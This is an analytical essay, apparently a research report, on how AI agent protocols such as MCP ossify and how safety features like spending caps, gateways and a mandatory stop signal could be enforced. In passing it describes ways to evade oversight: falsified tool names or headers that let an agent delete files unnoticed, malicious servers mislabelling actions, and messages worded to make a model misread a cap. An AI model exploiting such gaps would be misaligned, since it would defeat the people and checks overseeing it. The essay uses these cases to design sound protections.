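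Some changes have already affected gateways. When MCP dropped sessions, operators whose load balancers routed requests by session identifier had to replace their routing rules. The mismatch error's code also changed from −32001 to −32020, and Körbächer found that the C# SDK's documentation still had the old number a month after the release.

Even a confirmation step can conflict with a header rule. After the user approves a deletion, the client resends the call with the user's answer attached. A gateway that counts `delete_files` headers will count one approved deletion as two calls, so a limit of ten calls a minute could stop the user after five deletions.

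### A few signals designed for the purpose

Supervisors need to see what an agent is doing to be able to stop it, but their equipment then comes to depend on whatever information is visible. As a compromise, Hardie proposes encrypting everything by default and exposing only a few signals that the sender intends the network to use. An IETF draft (2022) gives an example of such limited sharing, in which a network reports congestion without revealing its layout.

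QUIC has a signal of this kind, called the spin bit. The two ends of a connection flip it once per round trip, so an operator can measure delay by timing the flips. The ends don't need the bit for anything else, and QUIC's standard requires them to turn it off on a random share of connections, so equipment can't rely on it.

MCP's headers follow only some of Hardie's advice:

| Hardie's advice | MCP's headers |
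|---|---|
| Hide what only the two ends need | No. A gateway that decrypts the connection can read the whole body |
| Expose only what the network is meant to use | Mostly. MCP copies these fields for gateways |
| Let the two ends detect tampering | Partly. A gateway can change the header and the body together |
| Keep exposed signals separate from those the ends act on | No. The headers copy fields that the server acts on |

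The last piece of advice makes a protocol easier to change but harder to oversee. Hardie acknowledges that if a signal is separate from the rest of an encrypted protocol, the sender can falsify it without affecting the connection, and the network can't tell. A false spin bit spoils a measurement, whereas a false tool name could let an agent delete files unnoticed. MCP prevents this by tying the header to the body, but then any change to how MCP names or groups tool calls also changes what gateways receive.

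Invariants could make this dependence less harmful. A gateway now has to either block unfamiliar revisions or accept them without a guarantee that they still require servers to compare the headers with the body. If MCP's maintainers promised to keep that requirement and the version header in every future revision, a gateway could safely accept any revision dated 2026-07-28 or later. The existing twelve-month notice period gives companies time to adapt but doesn't guarantee that any feature will be permanent.

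The maintainers could also promise a header for the kind of action, such as reading, deleting or spending money. A rule based on the kind of action would still work when methods were added or tools were renamed. But the classification would have to come from the server's labels, which a malicious server can falsify, so a company would need its own list for servers it didn't trust.

### Gateways as authorised readers

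QUIC's designers used encryption to stop devices that neither endpoint had chosen from reading or changing traffic. HTTPS already does this for remote MCP servers, so an internet provider can't read a tool's name or change a spending cap. An agent gateway is different because a company deliberately routes its agents' traffic through it. The gateway usually decrypts each request, checks it and sends it on over a new encrypted connection, so encrypting more of the connection wouldn't stop it from reading the requests.

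Thomson and Pauly's advice has a similar limit. The only strong measure they recommend is using cryptography to exclude participants, but they say that authorised participants cause most of the problems. For example, the servers that disconnected when browsers offered TLS 1.3 were the systems the browsers were trying to reach.

A host could go further and encrypt the body so that only the final server can read it, leaving the headers visible to the gateway. The gateway could no longer strip out a spending cap or reject an unfamiliar field. But it also couldn't compare the headers with the body, stop confidential data from leaving the company or record which files an agent had deleted. The host would have to do all of this instead, and it might not if it were hijacked.

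A signature is usually a better choice than encryption for a spending cap, because the gateway can still read the cap. A gateway may still reject a signed cap it doesn't recognise, so somebody has to update the gateway. A company can update its own gateway before it turns caps on, but it can't update one that the airline runs.

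## Whether AI makes protocol upgrades cheaper

The airline could update its own gateway to accept signed spending caps if the work were cheap enough. Language models may make it cheap enough, because they can read unfamiliar formats, translate between them and rewrite old software. This is the best reason to expect that agent protocols won't ossify as TCP did. It is convincing for format changes, but much less so for changes that limit what an agent may do.

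### The translation argument

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents make it so cheap to connect two services that companies can no longer keep users by refusing to connect. Their argument concerns closed platforms but also applies to old protocol versions. Suppose a flight agent sends a field called `max_price` and an airline's server expects `price_limit`. A programmer used to have to write an adapter. Now a model can work out from the two descriptions that the fields match and write a conversion program, which then runs without the model. If the airline has no programming interface, an agent can fill in the form on its website.

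*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Its main evidence is WebArena, a test of how well agents carry out tasks on websites. The best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. These scores support the claim that agents can use interfaces built for people, but not the claim that a translated message keeps its meaning. Marro and Torr warn that agents may invent matches between fields or leave out critical ones, corrupting data without anyone noticing.

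Agora, a protocol described in *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), builds translation into the design. Two agents agree on a plain-text document that defines their messages, and refer to it by a hash, a short code computed from its text. If they use the document often, an agent has its model write a reusable routine for it. When the routine fails, the agents can correct the message or return to ordinary language and negotiate again. A new version is a new document, so old software has no shared version number to mishandle. But both agents must already support Agora.

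Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested how well a model calls a tool whose interface has changed but whose function has not. They renamed inputs, left outdated examples in descriptions and added similar-looking tools. A checker compared each call with the tool's current definition. If the call was invalid, the model received the errors and tried again. This process raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on the changed interfaces from 71.7% to 81.3% on one benchmark and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another. Retrying without the errors helped very little.

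The extra tools caused most of the loss in accuracy, and the new names caused less. On the first benchmark, the model got 22 calls wrong that it had got right before the changes, and the checker could detect 20 of them. On the second, it could detect all 45. Larger models would probably do better. However, the researchers chose changes that did not alter the meaning, so every correct call under the old interface had an exact equivalent under the new one.

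### Rewriting old software

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, but the result is in public use. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed".

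The work went in stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust, and tried it on three files.
2. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the other files. For each file, one copy wrote the code and two others looked for faults in it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, this took about two days, and nothing compiled at the end of it.
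3. Claude fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in some 12 hours.
4. Claude then kept repairing the code until it passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks.

The test suite made this possible because it was written in TypeScript and could run unchanged on the Rust version. Even so, it missed 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Zig always ran an instruction inside a check, but Rust removed the check, including the instruction, from the released program.

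Agents do worse without such a thorough set of tests. *SWE-Chain* (2026) gave coding agents written specifications for 155 upgrades to nine Python packages, with each upgrade building on the agent's own earlier code. On average, the agents' code passed 44.8% of the tests for new behaviour. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, passed 60.8%, but it caused roughly one previously passing test to fail for every four new ones it passed. Sumner used a newer model, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

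Most MCP servers are tiny compared with Bun, and an agent could probably move one to a new revision in an afternoon. But it could miss requirements that the tests don't cover. MCP's official SDKs passed every applicable check in the project's test suite but failed to enforce many of the specification's rules. An agent that stopped work once the same suite passed could leave out a spending cap's price check without causing an error.

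### Costs that remain when code is cheap

The owner of an abandoned server won't ask an agent to upgrade it, and about a fifth of the MCP servers in one survey had gone a year without a change. If the code is public, a stranger can rewrite it but can't install the new version on the owner's machine. A client can translate its messages into the old format, which keeps the server usable but can't make it check a cap.

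Upgrades pose a different problem for robots, vehicles and medical devices controlled by AI models. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) notes that models and tool interfaces change within days or weeks, while the machines can stay in service for decades. Morabito and Tatipamula fear "agentic ossification", in which manufacturers build methods of identification, communication and safety into equipment before anyone understands the consequences. Each partial upgrade can require new certification and leave a fleet running several versions. They give no cost figures, but earlier connected devices had similar problems when firmware updates failed and security certificates expired after installation.

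Faster coding may shorten protocol upgrades only slightly. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design restated in *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026), if a fraction *f* of a job becomes *p* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*p*) times faster. Suppose upgrading a hospital robot takes ten months, two for programming and eight for testing, certification and installation. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the upgrade still takes 8.2 months.

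Other features are worth little to the first organisation that adopts them. Suppose checking spending caps would earn an airline €50,000 in the first year if every customer's agent sent them, and proportionally less if fewer did. If the programming costs €20,000, the airline breaks even that year when 40% of agents send caps. If AI cuts the cost to €2,000, it breaks even at 4%. Cheaper programming can therefore help a feature spread from far fewer early adopters, though some must still adopt it before it benefits them. But it doesn't reduce the sales the airline loses by refusing fares above the cap. If those losses exceed the benefit, the airline won't check caps even if the code is free.

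### Old interfaces in training data

Coding models learn from existing programs, most of which use older interfaces. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three Python libraries. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5–10 percentage points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on unchanged ones. Telling a model which version to use made no measurable difference, but giving it relevant documentation raised accuracy by 10–20 points.

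The models had no tools in these tests, whereas a working agent can look up documentation. But Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent does this only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. If the old function still runs, the agent has no reason to check.

Even with full documentation, models can fail to write working code for an updated library. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 models descriptions of 270 library changes newer than their training data. Of the programs that tried to use the change, only 42.55% ran. Full documentation raised this to 66.36%, and asking the models to check their own work also helped. These were older and mostly small models, so current ones should do better. A tool can also detect an outdated function and replace it as the model writes, but *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that this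 doesn't change the model's tendency to use the old function.

AI coding tools may also favor technology that is already popular. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages and found much higher success rates in mainstream languages than in niche ones. This could lead developers to choose what is already popular, which would give future models more examples of it. The paper didn't measure whether developers respond this way.

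None of these studies covers MCP, but MCP's July 2026 revision has the features that cause trouble. Nearly all MCP code written before that revision opens with the old `initialize` handshake. A model trained on that code may write a new server for an old revision. The server will work because most new clients still support old revisions, so the developer will miss the July login checks without seeing an error. This is a new obstacle to upgrades, though probably a minor one, because SDK makers can supply current documentation and later models will learn from later code.

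### Valid messages that change their meaning

A model that can read any format may also accept a message that no longer means what the sender intended. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found a clear case in GitHub's MCP server. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both accept a request to create a code repository that gives only its name, but version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. Suppose a model reads version 1.4's description and correctly leaves out the privacy setting. Before the user approves the call, the operator returns the server to version 1.3. The same call then creates a public repository.

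MCP's version negotiation can't detect this, because it identifies the protocol revision, not the tool's release. Comparing tool descriptions doesn't always work either. In two other servers, Kim and Kang found releases that had the same relevant description but handled the same call differently.

Another test of the problem used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an artificial tool. The model prepared a call to the tool, whose default changed while the call was waiting for permission. The software sent a notice that the tool list had changed but kept the old call. All 12 calls held in this way had the new, unintended effect. The experiment shows that the failure can happen in a complete system, but does not measure how often.

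Kim and Kang's remedy is for a gateway to record which release the model saw when it formed the call. The gateway sends the call to that release for as long as it is available. It can use one replacement, chosen when the model formed the call, if an analysis of the replacement's source code shows that this particular call would stay within its approved effects. They compared this with simpler policies on six waiting calls, three of which would have become public:

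| Policy | Safe calls completed | Calls that became public |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only the original release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Approve the whole new release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Check each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The remedy needs a trusted gateway and a reviewed set of analysis rules for each tool. Four such sets handled 29 of 32 official releases without changes, and the other three releases needed human review. A simpler precaution also worked in the GitHub case, where both versions created a private repository when the call explicitly asked for one.

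Results can also change meaning on the way back. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, sent 18 prepared tool results, all valid MCP, through four agent frameworks (libraries for building agents). Patodiya checked whether information a program might need was still available at each point after the framework received it. In 13 cases, some frameworks preserved a required distinction and others didn't. In OpenAI's framework, for example, application code could still detect that a tool had reported an error, but the message prepared for the model no longer contained the error marker.

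Whether such a loss matters depends on what reads the result. Patodiya compared a strict reader, which took a value only from its proper field, with a tolerant one, which also searched the accompanying text:

| Outcome of 96 readings | Strict reader | Tolerant reader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, including correctly finding nothing | 49 | 74 |
| Missed a required value | 45 | 1 |
| Returned a wrong value | 0 | 5 |
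| Returned a value where the source had none | 2 | 9 |
| Found conflicting or unreadable text | 0 | 7 |

In one prepared result, the proper field contained the decision "deny" and the text contained "allow". With OpenAI's default settings, the tolerant reader returned "allow". Both readers were ordinary programs, so the test doesn't show what a language model would have done, and the cases were too artificial to estimate an error rate for real traffic.

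Later agents are unlikely to correct such a mistake. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), researchers put a wrong name into a message passed between agents. The error survived all three later hand-offs in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format. The agents could not recover the right name because nothing else in the message implied it. Agents would pass on a misread spending cap in the same way unless each one also received the traveller's original, signed limit.

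### When a recipient may guess

Suppose an airline's agent receives an unfamiliar search option that seems to ask for flights with low emissions. If it guesses wrong, the traveller gets a poorly sorted list and searches again. If the unfamiliar field is a spending limit, the agent might read €400 for the whole booking as €400 per passenger and spend €800 on two tickets.

Guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of error is below *B*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the amount a correct guess saves compared with asking the sender and *H* is the amount a wrong guess costs. For the search option, both amounts might be 10 cents, so guessing is worthwhile even if the model is wrong almost half the time. For the cap, a correct guess might save €1 of delay and a wrong one cost €400, so the model would have to be wrong less than about once in 400 guesses. Past error rates are a poor guide, because an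 attacker can word a message so that the model misreads it.

An agent that strictly rejects unfamiliar messages will keep working when it receives a stop signal it doesn't recognize. It would be safer for an agent to read messages generously when they might reduce its authority and strictly when they might extend it. The agent would pause and check with the sender if a message looks like a stop order, but would refuse apparent permission to spend more until it receives that permission in a form it fully supports. However, anyone who can get text in front of the agent could then interrupt it, and pausing halfway through a payment or a surgical procedure may itself do harm.

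### Which causes of ossification AI weakens

AI helps most with accidental faults in software that somebody maintains. Developers used to put off testing how their software handles unfamiliar values. Models can write those tests, repair the faults they find, and convert messages for partners who haven't upgraded. This also weakens the deadlock in which manufacturers wait for a new feature to spread before fixing the products that block it, because they need less demand to justify a fix that takes an afternoon.

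AI doesn't help with firewalls and gateways that block new features on purpose, because a lack of code isn't the reason their owners block them. It also doesn't provide an owner for an abandoned server, or a reason to adopt a feature that mainly protects other people. A model could write the airline's price check today, but the airline would still have to decide what the cap covers and whose tokens to trust.

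## Who can force an upgrade

An airline with no other reason to check spending caps might still do so if the main AI applications refused to book through servers that don't check them. Large mailbox providers have put this kind of pressure on bulk senders, and browser makers have put it on website owners. In 2019, competing makers of DNS software and services applied it together on an agreed date, and researchers measured what happened.

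### The 2019 DNS flag day

DNS has had a general extension mechanism, EDNS, since 1999. It allows longer messages and new features, and DNSSEC depends on it. When a resolver sends an EDNS query to a server that doesn't support it, the server should reply with an error. APNIC's *Measuring the impact of DNS Flag Day* (2019) explains that some servers instead dropped the query without replying. The resolver couldn't tell this from a lost packet or a dead server, so it waited, then tried again without EDNS.

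This workaround kept faulty domains reachable but slowed lookups. It also made resolvers use EDNS less with servers that supported it, according to *Google Public DNS participation in DNS Flag Day* (Dupuy, 2019). Workarounds from 1999 were still causing failures in 2018, according to *DNS flag days (plural!)* (Špaček and Surý, 2019). The owners of faulty servers had no incentive to repair them, because other people dealt with the consequences.

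The makers of four open-source resolvers (BIND, Knot Resolver, PowerDNS Recursor and Unbound) agreed that from about 1 February 2019 their new versions would treat a server that did not respond as dead. ISC (2019), which makes BIND, also listed Google, Cloudflare, Quad9, OpenDNS and Facebook as supporters.

The campaign asked very little of operators. According to its website, DNS Flag Day, software that correctly followed the original 1987 standard needed no changes. A server could keep ignoring EDNS as long as it replied.

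The website also let anyone test a domain. ISC's *DNS Flag Day, was it a success?* reports that people tested about 4.8 million domains in January 2019 alone. ISC attributed almost all of the silent servers to firewalls that blocked EDNS, and firewall makers published instructions for their customers. Three months before the date, the organisers had tested 23 million domains and expected 5.68% to stop working. Ten groups of name servers accounted for 85% of these, and the largest for 36%, so contacting a few companies could prevent most of the failures. A campaign in New Zealand cut the number of .nz domains at risk from over 8,000 to 508, according to Castro's *DNS Flag day, the aftermath*.

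The publicity still missed people who should have heard about the flag day. Kantor (2019) read a network operators' mailing list fairly closely but learned of it only about a week before.

Very little broke on the day. Špaček and Surý report that support lines were silent, that there were "no measurable problems", and that the domains left unrepaired were largely unused.

However, many resolvers had not changed. The APNIC article describes a test of 19,272 resolvers using a server that deliberately dropped EDNS queries. Resolvers that had changed would fail to look up a name on it. Before the flag day, 15% failed. The share rose to 42% by June and 44% by August, mostly because Google switched its resolvers over in stages until late April. OpenDNS, one of the listed supporters, hadn't changed at all.

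A faulty domain therefore remained reachable through more than half of the tested resolvers six months later, which helps explain the lack of support calls. The deadline probably achieved more than the refusals, since ISC found that repairs to popular sites sped up sharply in January, before the refusals were due to begin.

The organisers also had advantages that a campaign for spending caps would lack. They were enforcing a twenty-year-old standard, any owner could test for the fault, and the fix was often a change to a firewall setting. MCP's nearest equivalent would be a date after which clients stop falling back to an older revision when they receive an unexplained error. A server could stay on an old revision if it returned the standard error listing the versions it supports. This would prevent the accidental downgrade that removed the confirmation step on the company drive without making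 any server adopt a new feature.

### Who could do the same for agent protocols

| Who | What they could refuse or require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the main AI applications | Refuse to connect to a server, list it or make risky calls to it | Users may switch to a less strict rival |
| Maintainers of official SDKs | Turn a feature on by default or drop old revisions | Developers decide when to update |
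| Cloud and gateway providers | Stop hosting old revisions or block calls that lack a feature | Customers write their own servers |
| Server registries | Refuse to list a server | Existing installations keep working |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Bring companies together to agree on a date | MCP's maintainers control the specification |
| Governments | Buy only compliant software, or make compliance a legal duty | They need a standard to refer to |

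The makers of AI applications are in much the same position as the public DNS resolvers, because every MCP call starts with a client. Anthropic's directory for Claude lists only about 4% as many servers as Kraishan counted in the public registry. If most people use servers from the directory, Anthropic could protect many users by requiring a safety feature for listing, and few developers would have to change anything. But nobody has published figures on how MCP calls divide between applications or servers, so the extent of this power is uncertain.

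A directory also gives Anthropic a way to reach developers, which the flag day's organisers lacked. Anthropic provides a dashboard where developers of listed servers can see errors, delays and usage, and Anthropic could show an upgrade deadline there.

On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reported that its TypeScript and Python SDKs had each passed a billion downloads. The few teams that maintain these SDKs can therefore make a feature available to a large share of MCP developers. But the working group that coordinates the official SDKs has no authority over those maintained outside the project.

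Cloud providers can move faster than the protocol's own rules allow. Google Cloud deprecated support for MCP servers in its Cloud API Registry on 30 April 2026, set the shutdown for 30 July, and directed customers to its newer registry. Hosting is also somewhat concentrated, since one company, Manufact, hosts thousands of MCP servers. A host can replace the software that runs those servers, but it can't decide for customers what their terms mean, such as what counts as the price of a flight.

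The public registry could require each listing to state whether a server supports a feature, but it would have to rely on the developer's word because it doesn't record what a server's tools do. The Agentic AI Foundation is well placed to organise a flag day because it hosts both protocols. But its members would have to carry out the refusals, and OpenDNS's example suggests some might not.

### MCP's rules for changing the protocol

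The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have a formal policy for retiring features. According to the policy, large implementers at a March 2026 meeting called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

Under the policy, a feature is Active, Deprecated or Removed. To deprecate a feature, someone must write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) explaining why and what developers should use instead. The feature then stays in the protocol for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that deprecates it. After that, the Core Maintainers, who approve changes to the specification, may remove it from a later revision or keep it.

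They can shorten the wait to ninety days if the feature poses an active security risk, meaning that someone has published a security advisory or documented real attacks, and that developers cannot fix the problem without removing the feature.

Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists six deprecated features and says the maintainers have not yet removed any under the deprecation policy. They could remove the old HTTP+SSE transport first. The list allows its removal three months after the policy became final, but the July release announcement gave users a year.

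The policy retires features but doesn't end support for whole revisions. The maintainers left open how long the official SDKs must support an old revision, and an SDK may keep a feature after the specification has dropped it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* says that the Python SDK still implements everything the July revision deprecated, with a warning to developers. People who neither use an official SDK nor read the changelog get no warning, because MCP messages have no field for one. Unlike the flag day's organisers, the maintainers can't estimate how many servers a removal would break, because the project has no shared usage data.

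New features need more preparation. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a working group to sponsor the proposal and its author to build a working prototype. The Core Maintainers then consider it at one of their fortnightly meetings. A proposal that changes how the protocol behaves can't become final until MCP's conformance suite has a test for it. Anyone may write the test, but it must come with a file that links each MUST and SHOULD in the proposal to a check or explains why it has none. The maintainers introduced this rule because SDK developers were working from English text, and tests sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently (Model Context Protocol).

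The project uses the same suite to sort official SDKs into three tiers. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets these requirements:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| New protocol features | Before the revision's release | Within six months | No deadline |
| Demotion after four weeks of continuous failures | If any test fails | If more than 20% fail | – |

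The tiers help developers judge which SDKs to trust, but developers can still use a weak one. An August 2026 audit put the PHP SDK in Tier 3. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, the SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, and failed 38 of the 39 scored login scenarios. A Tier 2 SDK could fail every test of a new safety feature and keep its tier if those tests made up no more than a fifth of the total.

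MCP's existing way to cancel a task, `tasks/cancel`, is part of an extension, and Tier 1 SDKs don't have to implement extensions. A stop signal that every server must support would therefore have to be part of the core protocol. The MCP roadmap includes a plan to move tasks into the core eventually, and identifies a risk that the protocol's separate mechanisms for unfinished work might end up without a common way to cancel.

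### How long a mandatory stop signal would take

Suppose a developer proposes in December 2026 that every MCP server running long tasks must stop them on request. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, but proposals for it must be final by mid-January. Six weeks is unlikely to be enough to find a sponsor, build a prototype, pass review and write the tests.

The proposal would probably aim for September 2027 instead. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules releases for the last Tuesday of March and September, and the dates below are based on that schedule.

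| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late January 2027 | Planning begins; a working group agrees to sponsor the proposal |
| Late March 2027 | The Core Maintainers start reviewing proposals |
| Mid-July 2027 | Deadline for the final text, a working implementation and a conformance test |
| Mid-August 2027 | Test versions of Tier 1 SDKs include the stop signal |
| 28 September 2027 | The new revision adds the stop signal and deprecates running long tasks without it |
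| 28 March 2028 | Tier 2 SDKs should support it |
| 26 September 2028 | A new revision comes out two days before the twelve months are up |
| 27 March 2029 | First revision that can remove the option of running long tasks without it |

The calendar affects the last two dates. The last Tuesday of a month usually falls a day or two earlier than it did the year before, so the anniversary release usually comes just before a twelve-month wait ends. The wait then lasts until the next release, at eighteen months. The maintainers could avoid this by publishing the anniversary release two days late.

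The timetable also applies the policy beyond its original purpose, which was removing features. It assumes that the maintainers would treat "running long tasks without a stop signal" as a feature they could deprecate. The ninety-day exception could bring the last step forward to March 2028, but it probably wouldn't apply, because a missing stop signal is hard to describe as a vulnerability unless attackers are known to be exploiting it.

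**Clients could refuse servers without a stop signal as early as 28 September 2027.** From that day, the signal would be part of the specification, and running long tasks without it would be a deprecated option. Servers could still use that option, but MCP's lifecycle policy doesn't require clients to accept every compliant server. A company could act sooner by creating its own extension, because MCP lets a client reject a server that doesn't support an extension the client needs. The newest specification would not make the signal mandatory for servers until March 2029 at the earliest.

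A client that refused old servers early would cause less disruption if it kept using them for quick requests and refused only to start long tasks on them. The client would also need a way to check that a server's claim is true, since the conformance suite tests SDKs and not the servers that companies build with them. It could start a harmless task, stop it and see whether the server reports that the task has ended. This test wouldn't show whether the server had stopped any agents it had delegated work to.

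### Public standards work

In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work:

- industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies
- open-source protocols that their communities develop and maintain
- research on agent security and identity

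NIST is concerned that developers may face a fragmented market and low adoption if people can't trust agents or connect them to other systems. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes its contribution to industry standards as hosting technical meetings and analysing gaps. This work doesn't oblige companies to do anything, but it could still matter for procurement, because a government department that wanted to buy only agents with a stop signal would need a document that defines that signal.

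The IETF's most direct role in MCP is to supply standards for its login and identity rules. According to the November roadmap, MCP's planned work on agent identity will be coordinated with two IETF working groups: OAuth, which maintains the login standards MCP already uses, and WIMSE, which deals with how programs running in the cloud identify themselves. MCP's maintainers also want to finalise their rules for DPoP, an IETF standard that ties a token to a key so that a thief can't use the token without the key.

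Public bodies are therefore closest to helping with identity and delegated authority, the features that need the widest agreement. Neither NIST's three lines of work nor the identity plans in MCP's roadmap mention a signal that stops a whole chain of agents.

### Objections to concentrated control

**Anyone who can add a protection for everybody can also remove one.** MCP's maintainers have already deprecated Roots, which lets a client tell a server which folders to work in. Developers are meant to use ordinary tool inputs instead. This may work better, but a host that used to state its limits in one standard place will have to state them differently for different tools. Under the lifecycle policy, the Core Maintainers can complete the removal without another public proposal, although the MCP project said in May that removal would need one.

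Maintainers could remove a stop signal faster, under the ninety-day exception, if attackers learned to forge stop orders and nobody could repair the design. Application makers can remove user confirmation prompts in a routine update, without any such procedure.

MCP's main institutional safeguard is that its maintainers serve as individuals, partly to prevent capture by a single organisation, according to the project's governance proposal (Model Context Protocol). But maintainers work for companies with products to sell, including Microsoft. The twelve months' notice is probably a better safeguard, because it lets users and competitors object before a removal takes effect.

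Spreading the power among competitors also helps, though it makes upgrades harder to force. In 2019, OpenDNS was free not to follow the other resolvers. That made the flag day less effective, but it would also have let OpenDNS resist a harmful change. For agent protocols, a requirement backed by several application makers would be slower to introduce than one imposed by Anthropic or OpenAI alone, but harder for any one of them to reverse.

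These companies and maintainers would keep their power even if they never required a safety feature, so refusing to use it for protections would leave users exposed to the same risk of removal without the benefit of those protections.

**A mandate may also come too early and preserve a poor design.** MCP's maintainers removed batching after twelve weeks and replaced their first design for tasks after eight months. They could not do this so quickly under the new policy, which gives every active core feature the same twelve-month minimum. Suppose developers find a serious flaw in the stop signal soon after its release in September 2027. The maintainers could deprecate the signal in March 2028, but they could not drop it until the September 2029 revision unless it qualified for the ninety-day exception.

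Prototypes and conformance tests reduce this risk, and so does releasing a feature as an extension first, as the SEP guidelines advise. But a conformance test checks only whether software follows the design, not whether a design choice such as pausing a payment halfway through was a good idea. The flag day avoided the problem because engineers had used EDNS for twenty years before anyone enforced it.

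Waiting that long would make the upgrade harder for agent protocols, because MCP is growing fast and every server built without a stop signal will need an upgrade later. A reasonable compromise is to start with the simplest part and require every server to state, before a task begins, whether it can stop that task. Servers on the July revision already have to answer `server/discover`, so most could add this with little work. The stop mechanism itself could remain an extension while developers test it. An AI application could then decline to give a long or expensive task to a server that reports it can't stop the task.
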